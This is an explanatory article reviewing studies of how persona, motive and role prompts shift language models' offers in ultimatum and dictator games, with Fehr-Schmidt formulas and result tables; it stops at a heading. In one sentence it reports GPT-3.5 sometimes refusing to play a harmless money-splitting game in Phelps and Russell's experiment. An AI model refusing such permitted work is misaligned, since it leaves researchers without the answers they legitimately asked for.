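# How Persona and Role Prompts Change Language Models' Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games

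## The two games, what models offer by default, and what a persona prompt is

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments about dividing money. Economists have run them on people for decades because both games pit a player's own gain against fairness to someone else. Researchers now run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some hope models can stand in for human subjects, who are slow and expensive to recruit. Others expect firms to let models negotiate for them and want to know how much money a model will give away.

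Researchers often tell the model who it is before the game begins, for example a selfish person, a 54-year-old secretary, a rational agent, or a particular company's assistant. This text is called a persona prompt. To judge how it changes an offer, we need to know what the rules reward, how people play, and the baseline, which is how the model behaves without a persona.

### The rules and the selfish solution

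In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money, say $100, to give to a recipient, who cannot change the outcome. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all $100.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a division of money, say $80 for itself and $20 for the responder, which the responder can accept or reject. Each player gets the proposed amount if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if it rejects. We can find the selfish solution by working backwards from the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about money would accept $20, or even $1, because either is better than nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers $1, or even nothing, since a responder who gets zero either way loses nothing by accepting. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player makes the best choice available at each point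 in the game, given what will follow.

The offer is the share of the sum that the proposer or dictator gives to the other player. The acceptance threshold is the smallest offer that a responder will accept. For purely selfish players, both are at or near zero.

### What people do

People are more generous than that. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than two decades of experiments and found that dictators give about 28% of the sum on average. The amounts vary widely. In one 1994 experiment, roughly a fifth of dictators gave nothing, a fifth gave exactly half, and the rest gave amounts in between.

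Offers in the ultimatum game are higher and more tightly bunched than in the dictator game. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 ultimatum offers from several countries. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, about 4% were below 20%, and almost none exceeded half. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they rejected it. Even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income, 57% of proposers offered between 40% and 50%.

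So the same kind of person gives more as a proposer than as a dictator. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put the average ultimatum offer slightly above 40%, compared with Engel's 28% for dictators. The only difference between the two positions is that the responder can reject a proposer's offer, leaving both with nothing. A dictator who gives away $28 of $100 does so only out of concern for the other person or for behaving decently. A proposer who offers $40 has that reason too, but also wants to avoid rejection. Economists therefore interpret the difference, about $12 here, as strategic giving, or money offered to prevent a rejection. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people in different experiments. *Social preferences across different populations*, a set of meta-regressions on 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator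 observations, applies the same logic to whole countries: if fairness alone motivated people, offers in the two games would not differ.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a positive one, because it can come from a fair-minded player who gives half in both games or from a selfish player who expects the responder to accept anything.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's paper supplies the standard way of writing such preferences down. Let x be a player's own payoff and y the other player's. The player's utility is

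U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The parameter α (alpha) measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and β (beta) measures how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between zero and one. They also assume that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. A player whose α and β are both zero is purely selfish.

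The acceptance threshold follows in a few lines. Treat the whole sum as 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. The responder who accepts gets s, while the proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, and with no inequality either, so it is worth zero. The responder accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

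With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the sum. With α = 1, it is one third. For example, if a responder with α = 0.5 accepted $20 out of $100, they would be $60 behind, and 20 − 0.5 × 60 is −10, so they are better off rejecting. An offer of $30 gives 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so they accept. The threshold never reaches one half, however large α becomes, so a responder always accepts an equal split.

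The dictator's choice depends on β, the strength of the dislike of being ahead. A dictator who gives a share s of up to one half keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so the utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s). Each extra dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar but shrinks the lead by two dollars, which is worth 2β. Giving raises utility when 2β exceeds 1, so a dictator with β above 0.5 splits the money equally and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. This prediction is too extreme, as Fehr and Schmidt say, because many real dictators give an amount in between. They can fix it by letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead, but this makes the formula more complicated.

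The same formula shows how a selfish player can look generous. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rough population in which 30% of responders have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The lowest offers these groups accept are zero, 25%, 33% and 44%, respectively. A proposer with β = 0 who cannot tell them apart earns $45 on average by offering $25, because 60% accept. Offering a third earns $60, because 90% accept, and offering $44 earns about $56, because everyone accepts. So a player with no concern for fairness offers $33 as a proposer and nothing as a dictator.

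Language models show two kinds of behaviour that the formula cannot produce with any permitted values of α and β. One is offering more than half, and the other is giving more as dictator than the same model would offer under threat of a veto.

### What models offer without a persona

Araujo and Uhlig measured baseline offers in the ultimatum game by asking six models to split $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 with either a person or another AI model. They asked each version of the question at least fifty times.

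Average offers ran from 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, close to the selfish solution, to 68% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Between them came Google's Gemma 3 (23%), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (33%), the larger Llama 3.3 (44%) and Mistral 7B (62%). The two averages above half have no counterpart in the human data. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they like has pushed politeness too far. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing a model before and after such training, which they did not do.

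Many of the explanations that the models wrote alongside their offers describe rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. Mistral, advising a human proposer, recommended keeping $1 of $10 and offering $9 to make sure of an agreement. An equal split would have been nearly as safe, so avoiding rejection cannot explain the extra $4 unless the model misjudged the game. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that such a rationale does not show how the model arrived at its number. The age of the models matters too. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.2 from 2024, while the three models from 2025 offered a third or less on average.

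Most models' offers changed with the sum at stake. With each tenfold increase, the share offered fell by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 13 for Llama 3.2. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma's rose by about 6 points. The opponent mattered at least as much. When DeepSeek played on its own behalf against a person, its fitted offer was 50% at every stake. Against another AI, it fell from 54% at $10 to about 6% at $10,000. Most of the other models also offered more to people than to AIs, but Gemma offered much more to AIs.

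As responders, most of the models would accept low offers. The smallest share of the sum they would accept averaged 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3, 12% for Gemma and 16% for DeepSeek, but 36% for Llama 3.2 and 47% for Mistral. Solving the Fehr-Schmidt threshold for α gives about 0.25 for DeepSeek and about 7 for Mistral. These are only rough estimates, because the shares are averages over different opponents and sums.

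A low offer can earn the proposer less than a higher one, because the responder may reject it. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder rejects any offer under 25%. Under that assumption, human proposers who follow GPT-5 mini's advice when facing another person lose more than 90% of what they could have earned.

Araujo and Uhlig ran no dictator game, so none of this separates fairness from strategy. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran both games in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They took their wording from a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India, which used four sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a fifth of 200,000. Ten models each answered 150 times for every combination of game, sum and starting wealth. Only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

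For the six models released in 2025, simple averages over the five sums look like this:

| Model, as labelled by Polachek and colleagues | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 18.8% | 3.3% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 22.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.3% | 34.1% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.7% | 41.0% | −4.3 |
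| Kimi K1.5 | 5.1% | 34.6% | −29.5 |

Four of the six newer models showed strategic giving. Among the four older models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo did, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more when nobody could reject the offer. Ten models are too few to establish a trend, but strategic giving was more common among the newer models than the overall figure of five out of ten suggests.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that half of the models fail to grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game, but the wording of their prompts may also explain the offers. The Indian study had deliberately used instructions that encourage low offers, and the ultimatum prompt keeps them. It explains at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, but more briefly and without the argument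 about the responder. Kimi K1.5 offered 1 rupee out of 20 in every ultimatum trial at that stake, apparently following the prompt's recommendation. It may have accounted for the responder's veto and still offered 1 rupee because the prompt said the responder should accept any positive amount.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning shows how the wording of the instructions influences its offer. In one trial over 20 rupees, the reasoning alternates between the 1 rupee that the instructions favour and the 30–40% that it cites from human experiments, and ends at 5 rupees.

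This is not a clean baseline either, because every prompt in the study opens by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this request near the end of the ultimatum prompt raised offers by about 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus 4.1, lowered them by 7 for Sonnet 4.5, and left them unchanged for GPT-5.1. Telling the model that it already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine of the ten models, though wealth had made no clear difference to the Indian villagers. There is also some doubt about which models two of the labels refer to, since the appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models that the text calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

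The size of the sum had no consistent effect on the models' offers. The villagers' average offer fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro also made steadily lower percentage offers as the sum grew, starting from 6%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a third baseline in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. Under a neutral prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, played the dictator with 100 units to divide and gave away 46.4% on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing under Polachek and colleagues' less neutral instructions. The default offer depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, so a persona's effect has to be measured against the default for the same model and wording. All the models in these three studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for models released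 in 2026.

### Four kinds of prompt

Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. The prompts in these experiments fall into four kinds, and they ask different things of the model.

A stated motive specifies what the model should care about, such as fairness or its own payoff, and so nearly determines the offer. For a dictator told to care only about its own payoff, the only correct offer is zero, so such an experiment mostly tests whether the model follows the instruction and works out what it implies.

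A trait description gives the model a character but leaves it to infer the motive. The description may be a word such as "greedy" or "fair", or a passage describing a graded level of selfishness based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how readily someone puts their own interest first at other people's expense. The prompt doesn't specify what dollar amount corresponds to the trait, so the model has to supply one.

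A prompt that gives the model a demographic or occupational identity, such as an age, a sex and a job, contains no hint about how to split $100, so any change in the offer has to come from what the model has learned to associate with such people. Researchers who build artificial populations rely on these associations. Araujo and Uhlig cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which personas with a gender, age and personality brought the models' play in the ultimatum game closer to human results.

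An assigned role gives the model a function or position, such as adviser, assistant or player A. Any description of a game has to give the model some role, so its effect is easy to overlook. Araujo and Uhlig used no personas but did vary the role. In one version the model itself had $10 to distribute, and in the other a user had $10 and wanted advice. They estimate that switching from the first version to the second lowered Llama 3.3's offer to another AI from about 92% of the sum to 20%.

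Studies also differ in where they put the persona or role text. A chat model typically reads a system prompt, normally written by whoever deploys the model, and then the user's message. Araujo and Uhlig use the wording of the user's message to make the model either an adviser or a player, and their system prompt only sets the format of the answer. Polachek and colleagues put their request to act human in the text of the task. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) puts the persona in a description of the agent, separate from the question about the offer. Its baseline agents have an identification number and an empty instruction, while its comparison agents have an altruistic, fairness-minded persona.

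An experimenter can put a stated motive or demographic identity in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Two experiments that both test a "selfish" model can therefore differ in where the word appears, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

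## Instructions to care about fairness, efficiency, self-interest or rationality

The most direct of these prompts state a motive before the model divides the money. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) tested three motives on GPT-3, an OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT. He used games from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), an experiment in which the dictator picks one of two fixed divisions instead of naming an amount. Before each choice, Horton gave the model one of three sentences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". A fourth version stated no motive. Economists call the second motive efficiency, meaning that only the total matters, not who receives it.

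### One choice under three motives

In one of the games, the dictator can take 200 and give the recipient 800, or leave both players with nothing. A dictator who cares only about its own payoff picks the first option because 200 is more than 0. One who cares about the total also picks it, because the two payoffs add up to 1,000. But a dictator who cares only about fairness should leave both players with nothing, because that avoids a gap of 600 between them, even though it makes both poorer.

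In one game, Horton's most capable model, text-davinci-003, picked (800, 200) under all three instructions, as did every person in Charness and Rabin's experiment. In the other five games, it followed the fairness instruction and chose the division with the smaller gap. Horton comments that even an inequality-averse model seems to have a limit.

An ultimatum responder offered 200 out of 1,000 faces exactly these payoffs, yet people often reject offers that low, probably because a responder can punish the person who made the offer, while Charness and Rabin's dictator has nobody to punish.

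Four of the six games show how the motives can favor different choices. In each pair, the first number is the recipient's payoff and the second is the dictator's.

| Left | Right | People choosing left | Fairness favours | Efficiency favours | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (800, 200) | (0, 0) | 100% | Right | Left | Left |
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 31% | Left | Right | Neither |
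| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 78% | Right | Neither | Left |
| (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 67% | Right | Right | Left |

When instructed to be self-interested, text-davinci-003 chose the larger payoff for itself whenever there was one. In the second game, where it would get 400 either way, it chose the division that gave the recipient an extra 350. When instructed to be efficient, it always chose the larger total. It did much the same when the prompt gave no motive, so by default it seemed to maximize the group's total payoff.

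Three smaller GPT-3 models chose the left-hand division whatever motive Horton gave them, except that one always chose the right-hand division when given no motive. Left is usually the selfish choice in these games, but Horton points out that the models may have been responding to the order of the options.

He also checked whether text-davinci-003 was repeating published results. When he asked it what share of people had chosen left in four of the games, its output was 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%. The correct figures are 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. So the model could not recite the findings, though it could still have learned from other text how a fair or selfish player behaves.

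Charness and Rabin describe these motives with a single formula:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other player's payoff

The weight w equals ρ (rho) when the player is ahead and σ (sigma) when behind. A self-interested player has ρ = σ = 0. An efficient player has ρ = σ = 1/2, which makes U half of the total. A player who dislikes inequality has a positive ρ and a negative σ.

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with ρ in place of β and σ in place of −α, except that σ can now be positive. A positive σ describes someone who will give up money to help a person who is already richer. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out, so their formula cannot describe an efficient player.

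In the first game, (800, 200) is worth 200 + 600σ to the dictator and (0, 0) is worth 0, so only a player with σ below −1/3 would choose (0, 0). In the third game, a dictator keeps everything when ρ is below 1/2, the same threshold as for β. Horton's instructions give the model extreme values of these weights, whereas a real person may care somewhat about fairness, efficiency and self-interest all at once.

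### Newer models follow the motive more closely

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a rewritten version of the 2023 paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model. Each model played each game 100 times under each instruction. Although the paper is recent, most of these models are from 2024, so the results are already out of date.

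When the prompt gave no motive, Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices and the other three models towards the larger total, and none of the four matched the human choices well. Nearly all of this disagreement disappeared when the prompt gave a motive. The models almost always chose the smaller gap when told to care about fairness, the larger total for efficiency, and the larger payoff for themselves for self-interest. Among the few exceptions, DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose (0, 0) when told to care about fairness, just as text-davinci-003 had not.

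The two versions therefore differ mainly in how many models could follow such an instruction. Only the best of Horton's four models could in 2023, whereas all four did in the later version, even though each came from a different developer and their defaults differed.

### Characters instead of motives

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 a character and left it to infer how such a person would divide money. They wrote three descriptions for each of five groups. The altruistic characters were a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The cooperative group included a diplomatic negotiator, the competitive group included a ruthless equities trader, and the selfish group included a cunning strategist who puts personal success first. The fifth group was a control, which used "You are a participant in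 a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and no description.

Language models can react to details that should not matter, such as capital letters or which option comes first, so Phelps and Russell varied six such details, including the labels on the options, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain its choice. They drew 30 random combinations of these details for each of the 15 descriptions, for a total of 450 simulated participants. They ran each one on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, at two settings for how random the answers are.

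Altruistic characters gave away 44% of the money on average and cooperative ones 38%. The control group gave 18%, selfish characters 5% and competitive ones 3%.

The researchers had predicted that altruists would give the most, but altruistic and cooperative characters did not differ statistically significantly in their giving in any version of the model. Selfish and competitive characters did not differ significantly either, so the five groups showed only three distinguishable levels of giving.

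The distribution of gifts helps explain this. Participants could choose among five amounts, but nearly all of them gave either nothing or $2, half the money. The control group's average of 18% is roughly what we would see if a little over a third of the participants gave half and the rest gave nothing, so it doesn't describe a typical gift. If GPT-3.5 treats half as the most anyone would give, a philanthropist has little room to give more than a negotiator. Still, a "selfless" person might well give more than half to a partner who has nothing, and the altruists' average stayed below half.

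Every participant, including those in the control group, read that "The object is to earn money for yourself", so the control group is not a neutral baseline. The prompt then asked participants to act in line with the role described earlier. These two instructions conflicted for the altruistic characters, and GPT-3.5 mostly followed the character. The control group had no character that called for generosity, but it still gave away 18%. It returned 1,469 usable answers, compared with about 1,600 in each of the other groups, because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to play or gave an invalid choice. If the refusals came from participants who would have given unusually large or small amounts, the 18% is slightly inaccurate.

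### Telling a model to maximise its own payoff

The control group's generosity also matters for instructions to be rational. Many economists call a player rational if they consistently pursue whatever they care about, so it is rational for a dictator with β above 0.5 to split the money equally. Others use "rational" to mean payoff-maximising. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of such experiments, treats both giving as a dictator and rejecting low offers as violations of payoff maximisation. In the first sense, "be rational" gives the model no particular reason to change its offer, so "maximise your own payoff" is a better instruction to test.

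Even this clearer instruction doesn't determine what a proposer should offer, because the best offer depends on what the proposer expects the responder to reject. A proposer who offers 30% can be just as self-interested as one who offers 1%.

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) used a system message that asked GPT-4 to pretend to be a human with three features. Every player had "payoff maximization" and "strategic thinking", and the third feature was either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". A proposer and a responder divided $100 in each of five rounds, and Guo ran 100 of these games for each pairing.

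| Proposer | Responder | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | $28.55 | 5.0% |
| Selfish | Fair | $30.94 | 17.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | $38.83 | 0.6% |
| Fair | Fair | $40.28 | 4.4% |

Changing the proposer's third feature from selfishness to fairness raised the average offer by about $10 to a selfish responder and $9 to a fair one. The responder's feature changed offers by only about $2 but had a large effect on acceptance. Fair responders rejected more than three times as many offers from selfish proposers as selfish responders did.

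These figures also give a rough estimate of each proposer's earnings. Against a selfish responder, a selfish proposer kept about $71 when its offer was accepted, and 95% of its offers were, so it averaged about $68 a round. A fair proposer averaged about $61. Against a fair responder, both proposers averaged about $57, because the selfish proposer lost through rejections what it gained by offering less. The estimate slightly overstates the selfish proposer's earnings, because responders were more likely to reject the lower offers, on which it would have kept the most.

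The selfish proposers offered about $30, far more than the smallest possible offer, but they may still have been following the instruction. GPT-4 was pretending to be a human and may have expected responders to reject low offers as humans do. In Fehr and Schmidt's example, such rejections make an offer of a third the most profitable one. The selfish responders' few rejections may also have been an attempt to maximise their earnings, because in a five-round game a responder can reject one offer in the hope of getting better ones later.

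Guo's design cannot show what "payoff maximization" does by itself, because every player's prompt included it. An earlier version of the experiment, which Phelps and Russell describe, comes closer. Its GPT-3.5 players were prompted with profit maximisation and strategic thinking, either alone or with "social preferences" added. Responders accepted more offers when the prompt included social preferences.

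Higher acceptance can come from more generous proposers as well as more tolerant responders, so this may not contradict the GPT-4 results, where fairness made responders reject more. Guo's GPT-4 responders rejected slightly fewer offers when both players were told to be fair than when both were told to be selfish, even though the fair responders were much stricter about which offers they accepted. An experiment that changes both players' prompts together and reports only acceptance can't separate the proposers' generosity from the responders' tolerance.

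The closest evidence from 2025 models is from the baseline experiments by Polachek and colleagues, where three of the six newer models offered more than a third even though the prompt recommended the minimum. Together with the 18% that Phelps and Russell's control group gave away, this suggests that general encouragement to earn money works less reliably than the sentence "You only care about your own payoff". The comparison is loose because the models, the games and the rest of the prompts differ, and none of these studies varied only the strength of the instruction.

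### What following an instruction can show

An obvious objection to most of these results is that the model is just following instructions. If it keeps the money after a researcher tells it to care only about its own payoff, this reveals little about what it prefers or whether it would be selfish without the prompt. Horton discusses a related complaint about simulations in general, that the researcher programs the simulated people and then reports that they behaved as programmed.

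One answer is that a simulation only needs the model to follow its instructions reliably. Horton compares a persona to a common practice in experimental economics, in which the experimenter gives a participant a card stating that each unit of a good costs 15 tokens to make. The experimenter takes for granted that the participant will act as if the cost were 15, and studies the prices and trades that follow. Similarly, a researcher can assume a selfish dictator and study what follows from that assumption.

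This answer seems right to me, but it makes compliance something to check before the experiment rather than one of the experiment's results. The check is worth doing, since three of Horton's four GPT-3 models failed it.

Horton and colleagues add that researchers don't directly control a language model's behaviour, because it still depends on the underlying model. This argument is weak for the simple dictator choices, since a few lines of code that pick the larger of two numbers would follow "You only care about your own payoff" just as well. It is stronger where the instruction doesn't determine the answer.

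Their most ambitious test used agents instructed to be fair, efficient or selfish. They first looked for the mixture of agents whose combined choices in the six dictator games came closest to those of Charness and Rabin's human participants. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% efficient, 10% fair and 53% selfish. For the other three models, it contained no fair agents, and slightly more than half were selfish.

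They then used these mixtures to predict human choices in two-stage games. In the first stage, player A either takes a fixed division or lets player B choose between two others. In one game, A can take 500 for certain or let B decide, which gives A either 800 or nothing. The instruction to care only about its own payoff isn't enough to determine A's choice, because the model must also judge how likely B is to choose the division that gives A 800. If A wants the highest average payoff, it should let B decide only when it thinks that chance is above 62.5%.

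Across the four models, the mixtures predicted the share of people who chose each option with a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the same models without personas. In square-root terms, the typical miss fell from about 43 percentage points to 31, which is still large. The improvement is real and goes beyond following the persona instructions.

Some of the improvement may also come simply from mixing answers, since a model that always gives the same answer can be wrong by up to 100 percentage points and a population divided between two answers can't be that far off. If the human shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, always guessing 50% would give a mean squared error of about 0.083, slightly lower than that of the mixtures. Horton and colleagues compare their mixtures only with models that have no persona, so we can't tell how much the three motives contribute.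 However, they cite an earlier paper by Manning and Horton (2025), in which personas with hobbies or favourite television programmes did little to improve predictions in Charness and Rabin's games. This makes it less likely that just any set of personas would have worked equally well.

Even a good prediction would not show that people really come in these three types. Horton and colleagues consider that inference too strong, since nobody yet knows why a particular prompt improves a model's predictions. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations, so it would be useful for others to repeat the test.

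The cases where an instruction favored neither option reveal more about the models themselves. Under the self-interest instruction, text-davinci-003 would have received 400 from either (750, 400) or (400, 400), and it chose the first, which was better for the recipient. Under the efficiency instruction, GPT-4o chose (400, 400) over (0, 800) every time, although the totals were equal and 78% of people in the same position kept everything. Both models were more generous than their instructions required. Two ties in two old models are thin evidence, and the position of the options could explain both choices, because the generous division was on the right each time. Swapping the two sides would be an easy way to test this.

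## Five levels of selfishness in the ultimatum game

Phelps and Russell invented their "cunning strategist", so nobody knows how such a person would divide the money. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, based their personas on a trait that psychologists measure in people. They described a person at one of five levels of selfishness, from D1 (lowest) to D5 (highest), and had 17 language models play the ultimatum game as that person. They compared the models' choices with those of people who had filled in a questionnaire about the same trait.

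The descriptions greatly changed proposers' offers but had a smaller and less regular effect on responders. Ferraz and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the game, but the wording of their prompts explains it at least as well.

### The trait and the human data

D stands for the Dark Factor of Personality. People who score high on one unpleasant trait, such as narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, tend to score high on the others too. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, treat D as the common core of these traits, much as some psychologists treat general intelligence as the core of different mental abilities. They define it as "the general tendency to maximize one's individual utility" while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify this, such as that the world is a competitive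 jungle or that other people are stupid and deserve what they get. The full questionnaire has 70 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account*, gave this questionnaire to visitors to a website that offers free feedback on D. Volunteers then played one of eight games. In the ultimatum game, proposers imagined dividing €40 and chose either an equal split or a selfish split of €32 for themselves and €8 for the responder. Responders imagined receiving the selfish offer and accepted or rejected it. Nobody played for real money, which may exaggerate the effect of D, because dark traits seem to influence imagined choices more than real ones.

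Ferraz and colleagues report 2,079 human proposers and 2,087 human responders, which is hard to reconcile with Hilbig and Thielmann's original paper. Its ten studies had 10,474 participants in total, an average of about 1,050 each. If the two ultimatum studies had 4,166 between them, the other eight would average fewer than the 800 that Hilbig and Thielmann considered the minimum necessary. Ferraz and colleagues may have counted each person twice. If so, the percentages would be unchanged, but the human results would look more precise than they are.

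### What the models read

The 17 open models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model played each role 1,000 times at each D-level and 1,000 times without a persona, then repeated all of these games with a different setting for how random its answers were. This produced about 204,000 decisions per role, or 408,000 in total. Changing the randomness setting made almost no difference.

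Every persona prompt named the Dark Factor, gave its range as 1 to 5, and assigned the model a number with a short description. The D1 person rarely harms anyone, puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain, and generally finds no excuse for selfishness. The D3 person balances their own interests with other people's and occasionally puts themselves first even when someone else loses out. The D5 person pursues their own interests ruthlessly, is willing to hurt or manipulate others for gain, and may even enjoy their suffering.

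An earlier working paper on the same experiment, also called *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), includes the full prompts. At every D-level, the proposer's persona prompt ends with a sample answer in which someone with a low D-factor values fairness and so chooses the equal split. A model at D1 could copy this answer, and a model at D5 could infer that it should do the opposite. The responder's prompt has no sample answer, so the two roles differed in more than the rules of the game.

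### How the proposers played

Averaged over the 17 models, the results were as follows.

| D-level | Proposers offering €20 | Responders accepting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| D2 | 77.3% | about 78% |
| D3 | 42.2% | 91.6% |
| D4 | 17.9% | 85.9% |
| D5 | 16.8% | 75.4% |

The proposers' D4 figure is the average across the two randomness settings, and the responders' D2 figure follows from their overall acceptance rate of 80.0%.

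Proposers made fewer equal offers with each increase in D-level, which explained 37.1% of the variation in their choices. Differences between models explained 23.1%, and differences in how models responded to the same D-levels explained another 22.1%.

People showed the same pattern. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted the human proposers into five groups by their D scores, equal offers fell from 90.0% in the lowest group to 34.4% in the highest. The models' drop of 74.5 percentage points was about a third larger than the human drop of 55.6. But people in the highest group only gave selfish answers to a questionnaire, which does not make them as ruthless as the persona described in D5. That group must also have been small, because 81% of all human proposers chose the equal split.

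A second comparison has a similar problem. According to Ferraz and colleagues, an increase in D of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, cut the odds of an equal offer by 78% for models and 49% for people. But these percentages are for increases of different sizes. One standard deviation is about 1.4 D-levels among the models, because the researchers used all five levels equally often, while among people it depends on how much the volunteers' scores varied.

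The largest drop, 35 points, came between D2 and D3, while D4 and D5 differed by only about one point. Ferraz and colleagues had checked that the descriptions were evenly spaced, using a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and measures how far apart they are. But descriptions that are evenly spaced in wording may not be evenly spaced in selfishness. The person described in D4 is already willing to exploit others, which is reason enough to keep €32. D5 mainly adds cruelty, which matters little when choosing between the two splits.

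The averages also hide large differences between models. At D4 and D5, 12 of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time, which means the other five chose the equal split in a little over half of their trials. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model, made equal offers in only 2.1% of all its persona trials. Even if all of these were at D1, it chose the selfish split about nine times out of ten at that level, where the persona puts fairness first. The smallest DeepSeek model made equal offers 93.8% of the time. The equal split was always option A, so these two models may have been choosing by letter rather than by the split itself.

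Ferraz and colleagues still rank this DeepSeek model as the most human-like overall. Its 93.8% average implies at least 69% equal offers at D5, twice the rate of the most selfish people. It scores well partly because most people make equal offers, so a high overall rate of them raises a model's score. The paper also reports this model's score inconsistently, as 0.89 out of 1 in one passage and no more than 0.73 in another.

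### When the selfish offer pays

Whether keeping €32 is profitable depends on how often responders accept €8. Let p be the probability that they do, and assume that they always accept an equal split. The selfish offer earns 32p on average and the equal split earns 20, so the selfish offer pays more when

32p > 20, or p > 0.625

Of the human responders, 81% accepted the selfish offer, so it earns an average of 32 × 0.81, or about €25.90, which is nearly €6 more than the equal split. A proposer who wants the highest average payoff should therefore make the selfish offer despite the 19% chance of getting nothing, because the threat of rejection is too weak to make strategic giving worthwhile.

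A proposer doesn't know this in advance, though. In Fehr and Schmidt's rough estimate of the population, only the 30% of responders with α = 0 would accept €8, so the selfish offer would earn €9.60 on average. Even a completely selfish proposer who expects such responders should choose the equal split.

The formula also explains why a small change in selfishness can reverse the choice. A proposer whose selfish offer is accepted ends up €24 ahead, so the result is worth 32 − 24β to them. With an 81% chance of acceptance, the equal split is better when

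20 > 0.81 × (32 − 24β), or β > 0.30

A proposer with β = 0.29 keeps €32 and one with β = 0.32 offers €20, although their attitudes are almost the same. If proposers could offer any amount, their offers might change gradually with β instead.

Ferraz and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models from 2025 that they tested separately. Both models chose the equal split in every trial at D1 and D2 and in none from D3 upwards. Each model played each role in only 200 trials, or about 40 at each D-level. More trials would probably not change such a uniform result, but different descriptions might change where the models switch.

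The models had already switched completely at D3, which is odd because D3 describes someone who is only occasionally selfish. A group of such people would presumably make some offers of each kind. The models seem to always pick whichever option fits the description better, which is a problem for researchers who want a simulated population to vary as much as a real one.

### The missing baseline

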